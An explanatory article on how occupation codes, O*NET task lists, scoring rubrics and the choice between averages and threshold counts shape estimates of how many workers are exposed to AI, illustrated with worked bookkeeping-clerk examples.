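# How occupation and task classifications bias estimates of workers' exposure to AI

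## What an AI exposure estimate is made of

An AI exposure estimate measures how much of the work in a job, an occupation or a whole economy AI could do or greatly speed up. Economists, statistical agencies and AI companies have published many of them since large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) came into wide use. Readers usually see them reported as the percentage of workers who are "exposed". Because nobody can observe every worker's day, almost all of the estimates rely on existing lists of occupations, each with a code, and of the tasks that people in each occupation perform. Government agencies wrote those lists to count workers and describe jobs. Where the lists are coarse or out of date, an estimate can count the wrong workers as exposed.

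### What exposure means

Exposure concerns what AI is technically able to do. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked in *GPTs are GPTs* whether access to an LLM, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half. They treated the answer as a proxy for potential economic impact, without distinguishing AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one.

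A task can be exposed to AI without anybody using AI for it. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that exposure measures assess feasibility and leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how fast it happens. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared what AI could feasibly do with what people used Claude for at work. Actual use was a fraction of the feasible amount in most sectors, Fortune (2026) reported.

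Productivity gains and job losses are even further removed from what an exposure score measures. In the research that del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors reviewed, AI raised productivity by roughly 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. The evidence on employment was mixed. US companies that adopted AI cut hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while the effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%. A score built from a list of tasks would be the same for a clerk in either country. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which now sorts occupations into four exposure categories, warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that a category is not a forecast of employment, wages or productivity, or an estimate of the probability of adoption, and that "high" exposure does not necessarily mean that employment will decline.

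### The chain of steps

Most estimates go through the same sequence:

1. List the tasks of each occupation.
2. Score each task for what AI could do with it.
3. Give each task a weight, so that the weights within an occupation add up to one.
4. Average the weighted scores into one score for the occupation.
5. Attach the number of people who work in that occupation.
6. Add up the occupations and report a total.

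If task *t* has score *s* and weight *w*, the occupation's score is the sum of *w* × *s* over its tasks. If occupation *o* has score *S* and *N* workers, average exposure across the economy is the sum of *N* × *S* divided by the sum of *N*. Calculating exposure this way means assuming that a job is the sum of its listed tasks. Eloundou and her co-authors acknowledged that some tasks depend on others, that task lists may omit some skills, and that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people work.

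For step 1, US studies usually use O\*NET, the Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and working conditions of each occupation. Its task list consists of task statements, each a single line describing a piece of work. The version that Eloundou and colleagues used had 19,265 task statements.

O\*NET's entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, for example, lists 28 task statements, 13 of them "core" and 15 "supplemental", each with an importance score out of 100. The core tasks range in importance from operating accounting software (94) to matching order forms with invoices (78). The supplemental ones include payroll, bank deposits, tax forms and inventory records. The same list covers account clerks, accounting technicians and accounts payable specialists.

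### Scoring the tasks

Eloundou and colleagues wrote a rubric for step 2 that is still used, though the models it described have been superseded. The rater imagines a worker of average expertise who has a laptop, the usual software and the most powerful LLM that OpenAI offered at the time. The rater assumes that this LLM can take in up to 2,000 words and has no access to facts from the past year unless the user supplies them. The rater then puts the task into one of three classes.

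- **E0, no exposure.** The LLM cannot halve the time the task takes at equivalent quality. Tasks that need a high degree of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, also go here.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The LLM alone, through an ordinary chat window, can halve the time at equivalent quality. Writing, translating, summarising and coding are typical.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The LLM alone may not do it, but one can easily imagine software built on top of it that would, for instance a tool that searches a company's own records.

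"Equivalent quality" has a specific sense: whoever receives the work would not notice, or would not care, that an LLM had helped. The 50% line is a judgement call. The study's authors call it somewhat arbitrary and say that they picked it because raters could interpret it easily, and because they guessed that real time savings would fall short of the estimates. (The rubric also had a fourth label, E3, for tasks that need image capabilities, which the analysis folds into E2.)

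In the study's worked examples, cleaning and repairing equipment after an inspection is rated E0 because more than half of the task must be done by hand. Prescribing allergy medication is rated E2 because the model can suggest diagnoses and draft the prescription, but a person still has to make the final decision.

The study computes three scores from these classes. The lowest, α, counts only E1 tasks. The highest, ζ, counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. The one the study mainly reports, β, gives an E1 task a full point and an E2 task half a point, on the reasoning that extra software takes extra investment. Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4 both applied the rubric. Under β, which distinguishes all three classes, the human annotators and GPT-4 agreed on 65.6% of labels. The human annotators knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, which the authors acknowledge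 as a weakness.

The labels below illustrate how the 2023 rubric might apply to the clerks. They follow the rubric's wording and do not come from the study's data.

| O\*NET task | Category | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive, record, and bank cash, checks, and vouchers | Core | E0 | Somebody has to handle the cash |
| Code documents according to company procedures | Core | E1 | The clerk can paste the document and the procedure into a chat window |
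| Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information | Core | E2 | The model needs a connection to the company's records |
| Prepare and process payroll information | Supplemental | E2 | As above |
| Prepare purchase orders and expense reports | Supplemental | E1 | Short, standard documents |

Suppose a rater labels the remaining tasks in the same way and ends up with one E1, eight E2 and four E0 among the core tasks, and two E1, twelve E2 and one E0 among the supplemental ones. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental tasks, so the clerks' list has a total weight of 13 × 2 + 15 = 41. The core tasks earn 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5 points, doubled to 10, and the supplemental tasks earn 2 + 12 × 0.5 = 8. The β score is 18 ÷ 41, or 0.44. The same labels give 0.10 under α and 0.78 under ζ. Because most of a clerk's listed tasks are E2, the choice of how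 much an E2 task counts changes the occupation's score more than relabeling any single task would.

Payroll gets half the weight of matching invoices because O\*NET classifies it as supplemental, even though its importance score of 93 is higher than those of twelve of the thirteen core tasks.

### The rubric since 2023

The AI system imagined in the rubric is now more than three years old, and recent studies have replaced it but kept the classes. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) keeps the four classes so that its results stay comparable, but redefines each one for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step work on their own. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (November 2026) also updates the definitions. Its reference system is a chatbot that can reason, plan, browse the public web and work in ordinary office software through the worker's own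 access. A task is E2 only if it would require additional AI software, deeper integration with the employer's systems or access to internal data.

That change matters a good deal for bookkeeping. A 2023 chat window could not update a spreadsheet without extra software, but a 2026 agent logged in as the clerk can. If all twenty E2 tasks in the example moved to E1, the β score would rise from 0.44 to 0.78 with no change in the task list, the weights or the clerks' working day. The 0.78 is an upper bound, because some of the clerks' tasks need internal systems.

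*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) identifies three constraints in the original score (a 2023 model, an American taxonomy and a division of work into separate tasks) and argues that they compound one another. The 2026 rubrics update the model but leave the other two constraints in place.

### Other ways to score

The most common approach is to have people or models rate tasks against a rubric. Felten, Raj and Seamans used ability ratings instead, asking survey respondents whether ten AI applications were related to the abilities that O\*NET records for each occupation. Observed-use measures match records of what people ask AI systems to do with task lists or work activities, as Massenkoff and McCrory did with Claude and a Microsoft team did with its Copilot assistant. A few researchers have compared the text of patents with descriptions of tasks.

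These families are not fully independent. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the Massenkoff and McCrory measure gives a task a score of zero if it draws fewer than about 100 queries, however feasible it is. A task also scores zero if its β value in the Eloundou study is below 0.5. This rule excludes about 44% of tasks, so a label from 2023 can override evidence of use from 2025.

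The choice of method also matters more at the top of the scale than in the middle. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) tests how well the basic skills recorded in O\*NET predict two measures of exposure, one based on rubric scores and the other on simulations. For moderate-or-higher exposure, the skills explain 74% of the variation in the rubric measure and 72% in the simulation measure. For high exposure, they explain 53% and 9%. Methods that broadly agree on which occupations are exposed to AI may therefore disagree on which are most exposed.

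### From scores to workers

Step 5 requires a count of workers, and the agencies that count workers use their own occupation codes. The United States uses the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), a four-level hierarchy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification* lists 23 major groups at the top level and 867 detailed occupations at the bottom. The equivalent for international comparison is ISCO-08, from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. The ILO's *International standard classification of occupations 2008 (ISCO-08)* also has four levels, but only 436 unit groups at the bottom.

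| Level | SOC (2018) | ISCO-08 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 23 major groups | 10 major groups |
| Second | 98 minor groups | 43 sub-major groups |
| Third | 459 broad occupations | 130 minor groups |
| Bottom | 867 detailed occupations | 436 unit groups |

O\*NET splits some of the SOC's detailed occupations into finer ones. Its current taxonomy has 1,016 occupational titles, of which 923 have data, according to O\*NET. Because its task lists cover finer occupations than many headcounts do, researchers have to join the two with a crosswalk, a table that links the codes of one classification to those of another.

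Household surveys use even coarser occupation categories. The Current Population Survey, the main US source on who works in what job, records an occupation code for a person's main job and any second job. The Census Bureau developed its list of codes from the SOC, according to its *Industry and Occupation Classification*. The list keeps the SOC's basic structure but merges some detailed occupations. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census 2018 Occupation Codes* gives astronomers and physicists one shared code, and does the same for chemists and materials scientists. Researchers who score astronomers and physicists separately must combine the two scores before matching them to a headcount from this survey.

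The last step combines occupations' exposure scores with their headcounts. Suppose an economy has only a million bookkeeping clerks, with a score of 0.44, and half a million dishwashers, an occupation in which Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks. Average exposure is (1,000,000 × 0.44 + 500,000 × 0) ÷ 1,500,000, or about 29%. Researchers can report this average or the number of workers in occupations above a threshold, such as half of tasks exposed. Eloundou and colleagues' most quoted result, that about 19% of US workers may see at least half of their tasks affected, uses a threshold.

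## Deciding whether to report an average or a count

An average and a threshold count calculated from the same scores and headcounts can respond very differently to a change in the scores. In the small economy of clerks and dishwashers, average exposure was 29%, and nobody worked in an occupation with a score of 0.5 or more, because clerks scored 0.44 and dishwashers scored zero. Raising the clerks' score to 0.78, their upper bound with a 2026 agent, increases the average to 52% and the count from zero to a million people, two-thirds of the workforce. The two measures also respond differently to a change in the occupation codes.

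### Merging codes leaves the average alone

With *S* for an occupation's score and *N* for its headcount, as before, national exposure *E* is:

*E* = (*N*₁*S*₁ + *N*₂*S*₂ + …) ÷ (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + …)

Within each *S*, the ideal weight for a task is its share of working time. *Who Uses AI?* (2026), which studies distortions in exposure measures based on AI platforms' records, defines an occupation's true exposure as the sum of its task scores, each multiplied by the share of the occupation's working time spent on that task.

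Suppose a statistical agency merges occupations 1 and 2. The new code has *N*₁ + *N*₂ workers and a score of (*N*₁*S*₁ + *N*₂*S*₂) ÷ (*N*₁ + *N*₂). Their product is *N*₁*S*₁ + *N*₂*S*₂, which is what the separate codes contributed, so *E* does not change. The national average would still be correct if the agency put the whole workforce under one code.

That holds only if the weights are right. Take 100 workers, of whom 20 have 90% of their work exposed and 80 have 30%. Weighted by headcount, the average is 18 + 24 = 42%. An analyst who does not know the headcounts and gives the two specialties equal weight gets 60%. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which classifies tasks country by country, also gives classes equal weight because credible class sizes are unavailable at that level of detail. Recalculating its results with employment weights changed aggregate exposure, although the task labels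 stayed the same.

The average also treats every exposed hour as worth the same, which finer codes cannot fix. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) cites research in which two occupations with equal averages face different effects, because in one of them the exposed tasks follow one another or an unexposed task delays the rest.

### Merging codes changes the count

A threshold count records whether each worker's score passes a cutoff. If the analyst has only one score per code, every worker under that code gets the same result. The table shows the 100 workers described above as group A and another 100 as group B.

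| Group | Workers and their exposure | Average | Workers at half or more | Count from one code per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 at 90%, 80 at 30% | 42% | 20 | 0 |
| B | 60 at 70%, 40 at 25% | 52% | 60 | 100 |
| A and B | 200 workers | 47% | 80 | 100 |

The coarse code misses 20 exposed workers in group A and wrongly counts 40 in group B as exposed. These errors partly cancel, so the combined count is off by only 20, but 60 of the 200 workers are misclassified. A national total can therefore be plausible even when the list of exposed workers is poor, which matters to a government that wants to offer retraining.

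An average puts only loose limits on the true count. Group A's 42% would also result from 84 workers at exactly half and 16 at zero, so its true count could be anything from 0 to 84. Group B's 52% would also result from five workers at 100% and 95 at 49.5%, so its true count could be as low as 5. The limits tighten as the average moves away from 50%. If the average is 5%, at most 10 workers in 100 can be at half or more, and if it is 95%, at least 90 must be.

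Many jobs score close to the cut-offs used to group them. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, sorted UK Civil Service roles into four groups by the average and the spread of their task scores. Around a sixth of the workforce, or 81,000 full-time-equivalent staff, fell within a narrow range on both measures, so a small shift in either cut-off would reclassify a large share of them.

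Coarse categories can also pull scores toward the middle, so that nearly everybody falls on the same side of a fixed threshold. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz scored occupations twice, first using Claude records sorted into about 17,700 tasks, then using ChatGPT records sorted into 41 broad activities. The task-based scores ranged from 5% to 62%, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, while the activity-based scores ranged from 27% to 40%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Some occupations therefore score above 50% on the task-based measure, but none do on the activity-based one. The coarser categories explain only part of this difference, because people use the two platforms differently and Steele and Cruz deliberately assumed lower exposure for the broad activities.

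### Counts magnify changes in the scores

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi recalculated the 2023 scores with different amounts of credit for tasks that need extra software or image capabilities. Raising the credit from 0 to 1 increased average exposure from 0.15 to 0.56, nearly fourfold. The number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 rose from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, more than thirteenfold.

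Progress in AI also changes a count more than an average. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) scored the same tasks from 0 to 100 against successive stages of AI. Between chatbots and today's agents, the mean score across occupations rose from 27 to 45, while the share of tasks scoring 50 or more rose from 8% to 41%.

The clearest case is a British study, *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025), which gave nine language models the same rubric and tasks, then weighted the ratings by how important each surveyed worker said each task was. Average exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 depending on the model, and the share of jobs with exposure above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. A stricter definition of exposure, which required AI to save half of a task's time instead of a quarter, cut that share from 29% to 4%. The two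 definitions still ranked workers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.91, so the team reports each worker's percentile rank. Ranks avoid the need to choose a threshold, but they don't show how many workers are exposed.

### Differences between and within occupations

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much workers' exposure differs. It splits exactly into two parts:

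total variance = variance between occupations + variance within occupations

The between-occupation part is the headcount-weighted variance of the occupation averages around the national average. The within-occupation part is the headcount-weighted average of the variances inside each occupation.

The national average is 0.47, and the averages for groups A and B each differ from it by 0.05, so the between-group variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. The variance among workers is 0.0576 in group A and 0.0486 in group B, which makes the within-group variance 0.0531. The total variance is 0.0556, of which only 4.5% is between the groups. If the agency gave each specialty its own code, the between-group share would rise to 100% without any change in anyone's work.

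An analyst who has only the two occupation scores sees the 0.0025 and may conclude that all 200 workers are about equally exposed, because the scores don't show the 20 workers at 90%. Better headcounts would not reveal them either. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which compares AI exposure with working conditions, reports results with both equal and employment weights, and notes that neither recovers variation within occupations.

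A large variance within a code doesn't show where its workers are relative to the threshold. If half the workers under a code are at 55% and half at 95%, the variance is 0.04, not far below group B's, yet the code's average of 75% gives the right count because both halves are on the same side of the threshold.

Published figures also split different kinds of variance. Ledingham and colleagues report that 65% of variance lies within roles, meaning among the tasks of one role. That variance would exist even if everybody in the role did identical work, and it would then cause no error in a count. In Eloundou and colleagues' data, averaging tasks into occupations barely changes the mean human-rated β score, from 0.31 to 0.30, but lowers the standard deviation from 0.37 to 0.21, so roughly a third of the variance among tasks remains. Dominski and colleagues find that three-quarters of the variance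 in the change in exposure lies between 22 major occupation groups, but they start from occupation scores, so their total already excludes differences among workers who share an occupation.

### Comparisons between groups of workers

Even when a single code gives the right average for all workers, it can give the wrong one for women, graduates or any other group whose members are spread unevenly within the code. Suppose that group A has 20 highly exposed workers, 15 of them women, and 80 other workers, 25 of them women. Women's true average exposure is (15 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.3) ÷ 40 = 52.5%, and men's is 35%. With a single code, both sexes get 42%, so the estimate shows no gap.

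Finer codes also change the rankings. Group B has a higher average score than group A, but when the codes separate group A's specialties, one of them ranks first at 90%.

Even with the codes fixed, a comparison can depend on whether the analyst uses an average or a count. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi sorted US workers into fifths by the median wage of their occupation and calculated both measures using the 2023 scores and their own index, which they calibrated to Claude usage.

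| Wage fifth | Average, 2023 scores | Share above half, 2023 scores | Average, new index | Share above half, new index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.177 | 4.7% | 0.086 | 0.5% |
| Second | 0.309 | 33.7% | 0.205 | 23.9% |
| Middle | 0.332 | 25.2% | 0.222 | 21.9% |
| Fourth | 0.437 | 40.8% | 0.349 | 30.6% |
| Highest | 0.498 | 34.2% | 0.418 | 38.4% |

On the 2023 scores, average exposure rises with each pay fifth, but the share scoring above half is larger in the second-highest fifth than in the highest. The new index lowers the highest fifth's average but raises its share above half. Reporting only the average or only the share could mislead readers about which workers the new index treats as more exposed. Because the fifths are based on each occupation's median wage, junior and senior workers with the same occupation code always fall in the same fifth.

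British data suggest that coarse codes distort such comparisons fairly little. Henseke and colleagues found that graduates rank 25 percentile points above workers whose highest qualification is at secondary level. Among workers in the same three-digit occupation, the gap shrinks to 2.7 points, and the gaps by age and ethnicity are no longer distinguishable from zero. So a British researcher with three-digit codes would capture most of the differences between these groups. The index may understate the remaining gaps, because its 44 activities cover only about a third of working hours and the models rated them for 25 broad occupational groups. Differences by age may also remain because, according to Dominski and colleagues, younger workers tend to do a narrower set of tasks than experienced colleagues in the same occupation, so one score can mean different things for the two groups.

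### The 80% and 19% headline

Along with the 19% figure, *GPTs are GPTs* reports that about 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by LLMs. Both figures are counts, and their wording describes individual workers. But Eloundou and colleagues calculated them by adding up the workers in occupations whose β score was above each threshold.

The count assumes that everyone who shares an occupation code does the listed tasks in the same proportions. Under the illustrative labels for bookkeeping clerks, a clerk who spent all day matching invoices would score 0.5 and one who only banked cash would score zero. Both are counted at 0.44, which is below half.

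The 50% line is measured on the β scale, which counts an E2 task as half a point. An occupation therefore scores 0.5 if all its tasks are E2, or if half are E1 and the rest are unexposed. The share of workers above the line falls from 19% to 3% if only tasks the LLM can do alone are counted, and rises to 49% if software-dependent tasks are counted in full. The choice of rater also matters. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, who used GPT-4's labels from the same study and slightly different methods, put 27.7% of workers above the line, although GPT-4's average β across occupations (0.34) was only slightly higher than the human raters' (0.30).

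A rough calculation indicates how far variation among workers could move the headline figure. If occupation scores are normally distributed with the human raters' mean of 0.30 and standard deviation of 0.21, about 17% lie above 0.5, close to the published 19%. Ledingham and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 0.10 among individual vacancies for economists, HR managers and lawyers. If workers vary around their occupation's score by that much, the share above 0.5 rises by 2.4 points to 19.5%. The share above 0.1 falls by the same amount, because the extra spread moves some workers above the high threshold and others below the low one. The net change at 0.5 is small, but the occupation-level count misses about 6% of workers who are above that threshold and wrongly includes 3.5% who are below it.

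## Choosing the list of tasks

The bookkeeping clerks' score of 0.44 is based on 28 task statements. If the list leaves out work that clerks do, or keeps work they gave up years ago, careful scoring will not correct the estimate. Most US studies use O\*NET's list unchanged, so the way O\*NET compiles the list affects nearly all of them.

### How O\*NET compiles its lists

O\*NET (2024) describes its survey method in a filing to the White House budget office, which must approve US agencies' surveys of the public. RTI International, the research organization that runs the survey, starts from a commercial database of roughly 18 million business establishments. It draws a random sample that favors businesses likely to employ many people in the occupations under study, then samples workers in those occupations at each business. RTI reaches the workers only through someone at the business, who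 hands out the questionnaires. The workers reply by post or online.

Each worker randomly receives one of three questionnaires, on knowledge, work activities or working conditions. Every worker also completes a task inventory, rating the relevance, importance and frequency of each task on a list that O\*NET has already drawn up for the occupation. This works well for ranking the listed tasks but less well for finding missing ones.

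Some occupations are too small, too new or too remote for this method. For about a quarter of occupations, O\*NET has instead surveyed experts (supervisors, trainers and experienced workers), whom it finds mainly through professional associations. Response rates are falling among employers and workers, so the program is enlarging its samples and expects that experts could supply data for 40% of occupations by February 2027. Experts are easier to reach, but a trainer may describe a job as the profession teaches it, which is not always how people do it. The survey also has more trouble reaching self-employed workers, such as freelance bookkeepers.

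The samples are small. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, put the average at 71 observations per occupation, all from a single point in time.

According to O\*NET's *Task Statements*, a task is core if at least 67% of respondents consider it relevant to their job and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5. Otherwise it is supplemental. Payroll is supplemental for bookkeeping clerks even though its average importance is well above 3, so fewer than 67% of them must have considered it relevant to their job.

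The other cut-off determines whether a task appears at all. Since release 29.0, in August 2024, O\*NET has dropped any task that fewer than 25% of respondents consider relevant. The minimum used to be 10%, according to the release history in O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. With 71 respondents, even a perfectly random sample has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way for a share near 25%, and about 11 for a share near 67%. Whether a task stays on the list can therefore depend on who happened to answer.

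The higher minimum is especially likely to remove specialists' tasks. A task that only the 20 highly exposed workers in the earlier group A do has a relevance of 20%, which was enough to keep it on the list before 2024 but no longer is. If the specialists do only such tasks, the list describes just the other 80 workers, and the occupation's score falls from 42% to 30%. Merging codes leaves the average unchanged only if the merged list still includes every worker's tasks.

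The rule also makes lists from different years hard to compare. Eloundou and colleagues scored 19,265 task statements from release 27.2. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of which tasks AI agents could take over or assist with, used release 29.2, which has 18,796 statements, or 469 fewer. The new minimum affected 466 statements in 228 occupations whose workers O\*NET had not surveyed again. A comparison of the two releases would therefore show tasks disappearing even though nobody's work had changed.

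Analysts also edit the lists, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the work. In release 28.3 they reworded statements for 39 occupations to update the language about people with disabilities. Researchers then drop some of the tasks. The agents study kept only tasks that workers do more than once a month and that GPT-4o classified as possible to finish on a computer, in occupations that mainly involve computer work. That left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations, or 11% of the statements. An average over those tasks describes only the regular computer work in those occupations.

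### Emerging tasks

O\*NET also looks for emerging tasks, meaning new duties or substantial changes to existing ones. For release 29.3, it used ChatGPT and subject-matter experts to identify drone-related tasks in 55 occupations. Singulariki's *Where work is changing*, a third-party tabulation of release 30.3, counts 275 new and 53 revised tasks across 235 occupations. Shampooers are among the occupations with the most new tasks, which suggests the count partly reflects where analysts have looked recently.

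These tasks are easy to overlook. O\*NET's *Appendix 5. Historical Summary of Database Content Changes* lists "Emerging Tasks" separately from the main "Task Statements" file, so researchers who download only the main file leave out the newest work. The 275 new tasks equal only about 1.5% of the main list, but they can have a larger effect on a single occupation. For example, four new tasks would lengthen the clerks' list of 28 by a seventh.

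### What "updated" means

O\*NET refreshes parts of every occupation's profile annually, according to its overview of data collection, and its summary lists all 923 occupations with data as updated in every year from 2022 to 2025. An occupation counts as updated if any kind of data about it changes, and the sources include job postings, machine learning and customers' suggestions. In December 2025, for instance, O\*NET gave all 923 occupations new lists of related occupations, but that year it published new task ratings for only 78 occupations and revised the task list of one more after an analyst's review.

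Grandison (2015) had heard that O\*NET updates only about 100 occupations a year, but concluded after a meeting with the O\*NET team that this was a misconception. The team's chart distinguished occupations that the survey had updated "comprehensively", in all their main components, from those with smaller changes. For anyone who scores tasks, the figure of about 100 is more useful than a total that includes the smaller changes, because task ratings come from the survey.

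| Release | Date | Occupations with new task ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 24.0 | August 2019 | 100 |
| 25.0 | August 2020 | 100 |
| 26.0 | August 2021 | 100 |
| 27.0 | August 2022 | 80 |
| 28.0 | August 2023 | 90 |
| 29.0 | August 2024 | 80 |
| 30.0 | August 2025 | 78 |
| 31.0 | August 2026 | 205 |

The last four releases in the table add up to 453 occupations. Release 31.0 has ratings for 911, according to O\*NET's *Task Ratings*, so at least 458, half the total, still have ratings published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The whole table adds up to 833, so at least 78 occupations have ratings from before August 2019. Both figures are minimums because the table counts an occupation twice if O\*NET surveyed it twice in the period. The survey answers are older than the releases that contain them. Meisenbacher and his co-authors found occupations in release 29.1 with data from 2006.

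O\*NET's release 31.0 was comparatively large. The release notes list new task ratings for 205 occupations and new or revised emerging tasks for 49, but the main list grew by only 42 task statements, from 18,796 to 18,838. Some statements may also have been replaced, which would not show in the net figure, but O\*NET mostly re-rates the statements it already has.

Researchers can check the age of each occupation's list because every row of the task file has a date and a source, and many rows also have the number of workers who answered. The date is that of the latest data, so a 2026 date can belong to an old task description that workers have rated again.

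### What the Dictionary of Occupational Titles had

O\*NET replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a far more detailed list that the US government first published in 1939 to help state employment offices match job seekers with jobs. The first edition defined about 17,500 jobs, according to *Summary Brief ONET* (2020).

Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, compared the Dictionary's 1977 edition with O\*NET's 2018 release. They extracted 114,873 task observations under 12,374 occupation codes from the Dictionary, and 20,024 under 974 codes from O\*NET. The average list grew from about nine tasks to about 21, but the number of codes fell by a factor of nearly 13, so a typical O\*NET list has to cover workers who would once have had a dozen different codes.

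The wording also became broader. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon treat "Counts bananas" and "Counts or weighs and bundles items" as the same activity. A rater applying the exposure rubric to the first task knows roughly what the worker is doing and where. For the second, the rater has to imagine a typical case, and two raters may imagine different ones.

This difference in style also complicates studies of how work changes. A researcher who counts every statement without an exact match as a new or vanished task will mistake a new editor's wording for a change in the economy. Removing punctuation, common words and word endings cut the number of distinct statements by 27%, from 134,897 to 98,937. The two researchers then had to match statements by meaning and allow for newer, broader tasks that had absorbed several old ones.

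More detail would not have helped much with headcounts, because the study had to group both sources into about 300 occupations to join them to wage and employment data. An exposure estimate built on the Dictionary's codes would have the same limit.

The Dictionary was also hard to keep current. A 1980 National Research Council review found many problems with its coverage and accuracy. SkillTRAN's *worker characteristics* gives the year of the last update for each of the 12,761 occupations in the final version. About 81% were last updated in 1977, and only one in eight in 1986 or later. Federal regulations still cite the Dictionary 23 times, including in rules on determining disability, so some decisions about people's capacity to work refer to descriptions nearly fifty years old. O\*NET is much less detailed, but its staff can revise part of it each year.

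Researchers can make task lists both detailed and current by collecting tasks job by job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Occupational Requirements Survey records the tasks of individual jobs. Nestoriak and Oh (2026), in *Work from Home*, sorted those tasks into O\*NET's categories of work activity and found meaningful variation across jobs within an occupation.

### Asking workers directly

Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026), in *TaskNet*, tested O\*NET's lists by building new ones for six occupations. Their interview system collected 2,726 task reports from 132 workers. Software then standardized the reports and merged them into 202 task statements, and analysts at the O\*NET Center accepted all of them. Another 318 workers in these occupations supplied 7,923 ratings of how relevant and important the tasks are. This averages 22 interviews and 53 raters per occupation.

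EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) reports the comparison with release 31.0:

| | O\*NET 31.0 | TaskNet |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements for the six occupations | 118 | 202 |
| Share of tasks reported by other workers that the list covers | 79% | 89% |
| Share of activities in job adverts that the list covers | 70.2% | 72.5% |

Of TaskNet's 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing description. TaskNet matched 75% of O\*NET's 118 tasks, leaving about 30 unmatched. Some of those may be obsolete. Others may be rare duties that did not come up in the 22 interviews per occupation, so replacing one list with the other could leave out real tasks.

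The coverage tests favour TaskNet to different degrees. The 10-point gain was measured on "other workers", whose reports had not been used to build the list, so it is not simply the result of testing TaskNet on its own material. However, TaskNet had 71% more statements, and a longer list will usually cover more. Job adverts are a more independent test because employers wrote them for a different purpose, and on these the gain was only 2.3 points. But adverts are a poor record of daily work, so the small gain does not cancel the larger one.

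When the researchers recalculated AI exposure with the new lists, it rose for some occupations and fell for others. This is expected, since adding missing tasks raises an occupation's score if they are more exposed than the listed ones and lowers it if they are less exposed. The survey method doesn't guarantee that the missing tasks will be more exposed or that they will be less exposed.

The possible error is easy to bound. Suppose that a list covers a share *c* of an occupation's work and gives that part a score of *S*. The rest could be anything from wholly unexposed to wholly exposed, so the true score lies between *c* × *S* and *c* × *S* + (1 − *c*). Take the clerks' score of 0.44 and, purely as an illustration, borrow the coverage figures from the six occupations. At 79% coverage the true score could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.56. At 89% it could be from 0.39 to 0.50. The wider range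 has the line of half exposed well inside it, and a million clerks could fall on either side of a threshold count because of tasks that nobody wrote down. (The coverage figures count reports of tasks, which are not the same as hours of work, so the real range could be wider or narrower.)

AI created some of the missing work. EconoTimes reports that Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train AI models, attributed the creation or reshaping of five of the tasks to AI adoption. These include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material. A task list from before 2022 is unlikely to contain them, so an exposure estimate based on it would leave out how AI has changed the job.

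The evidence shows that O\*NET's lists have gaps, but six occupations out of 923 are too few to show how large the gaps are in general. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, points out that the method uses AI to process the interviews, so errors in the descriptions or in merging them need further checks. He also notes that the analysts' acceptance of the 202 statements did not add them to the public database. The analysts' review was not fully independent, since Phil Lewis, one of the six co-authors, has also co-written O\*NET's own research. The 132 interviews also cannot show what the result would be for occupations outside the six. Whether estimated exposure rises or falls has to be established separately for each occupation.

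### Task lists from job adverts

Interviews are slow to arrange for 900 occupations, whereas employers publish millions of job adverts each year. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander built the open Job Ad Analysis Toolkit (JAAT) to turn advert text into data that fits O\*NET's structure. One of its tools, TaskMatch, finds the O\*NET task statements closest to an advert's text. They applied the toolkit to more than 155 million adverts from the National Labor Exchange, a US job-posting service, and produced monthly figures by occupation, industry and state for 2015 to 2025.

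Job adverts provide more frequent data than the O\*NET survey, which has one snapshot per occupation, often several years old, and was not designed to track change over time. With adverts, a researcher can see whether employers mentioned a task more often in 2025 than in 2019. Adverts also differ between employers, so they can show how jobs under one occupation code vary. The UK Civil Service study used them for this purpose.

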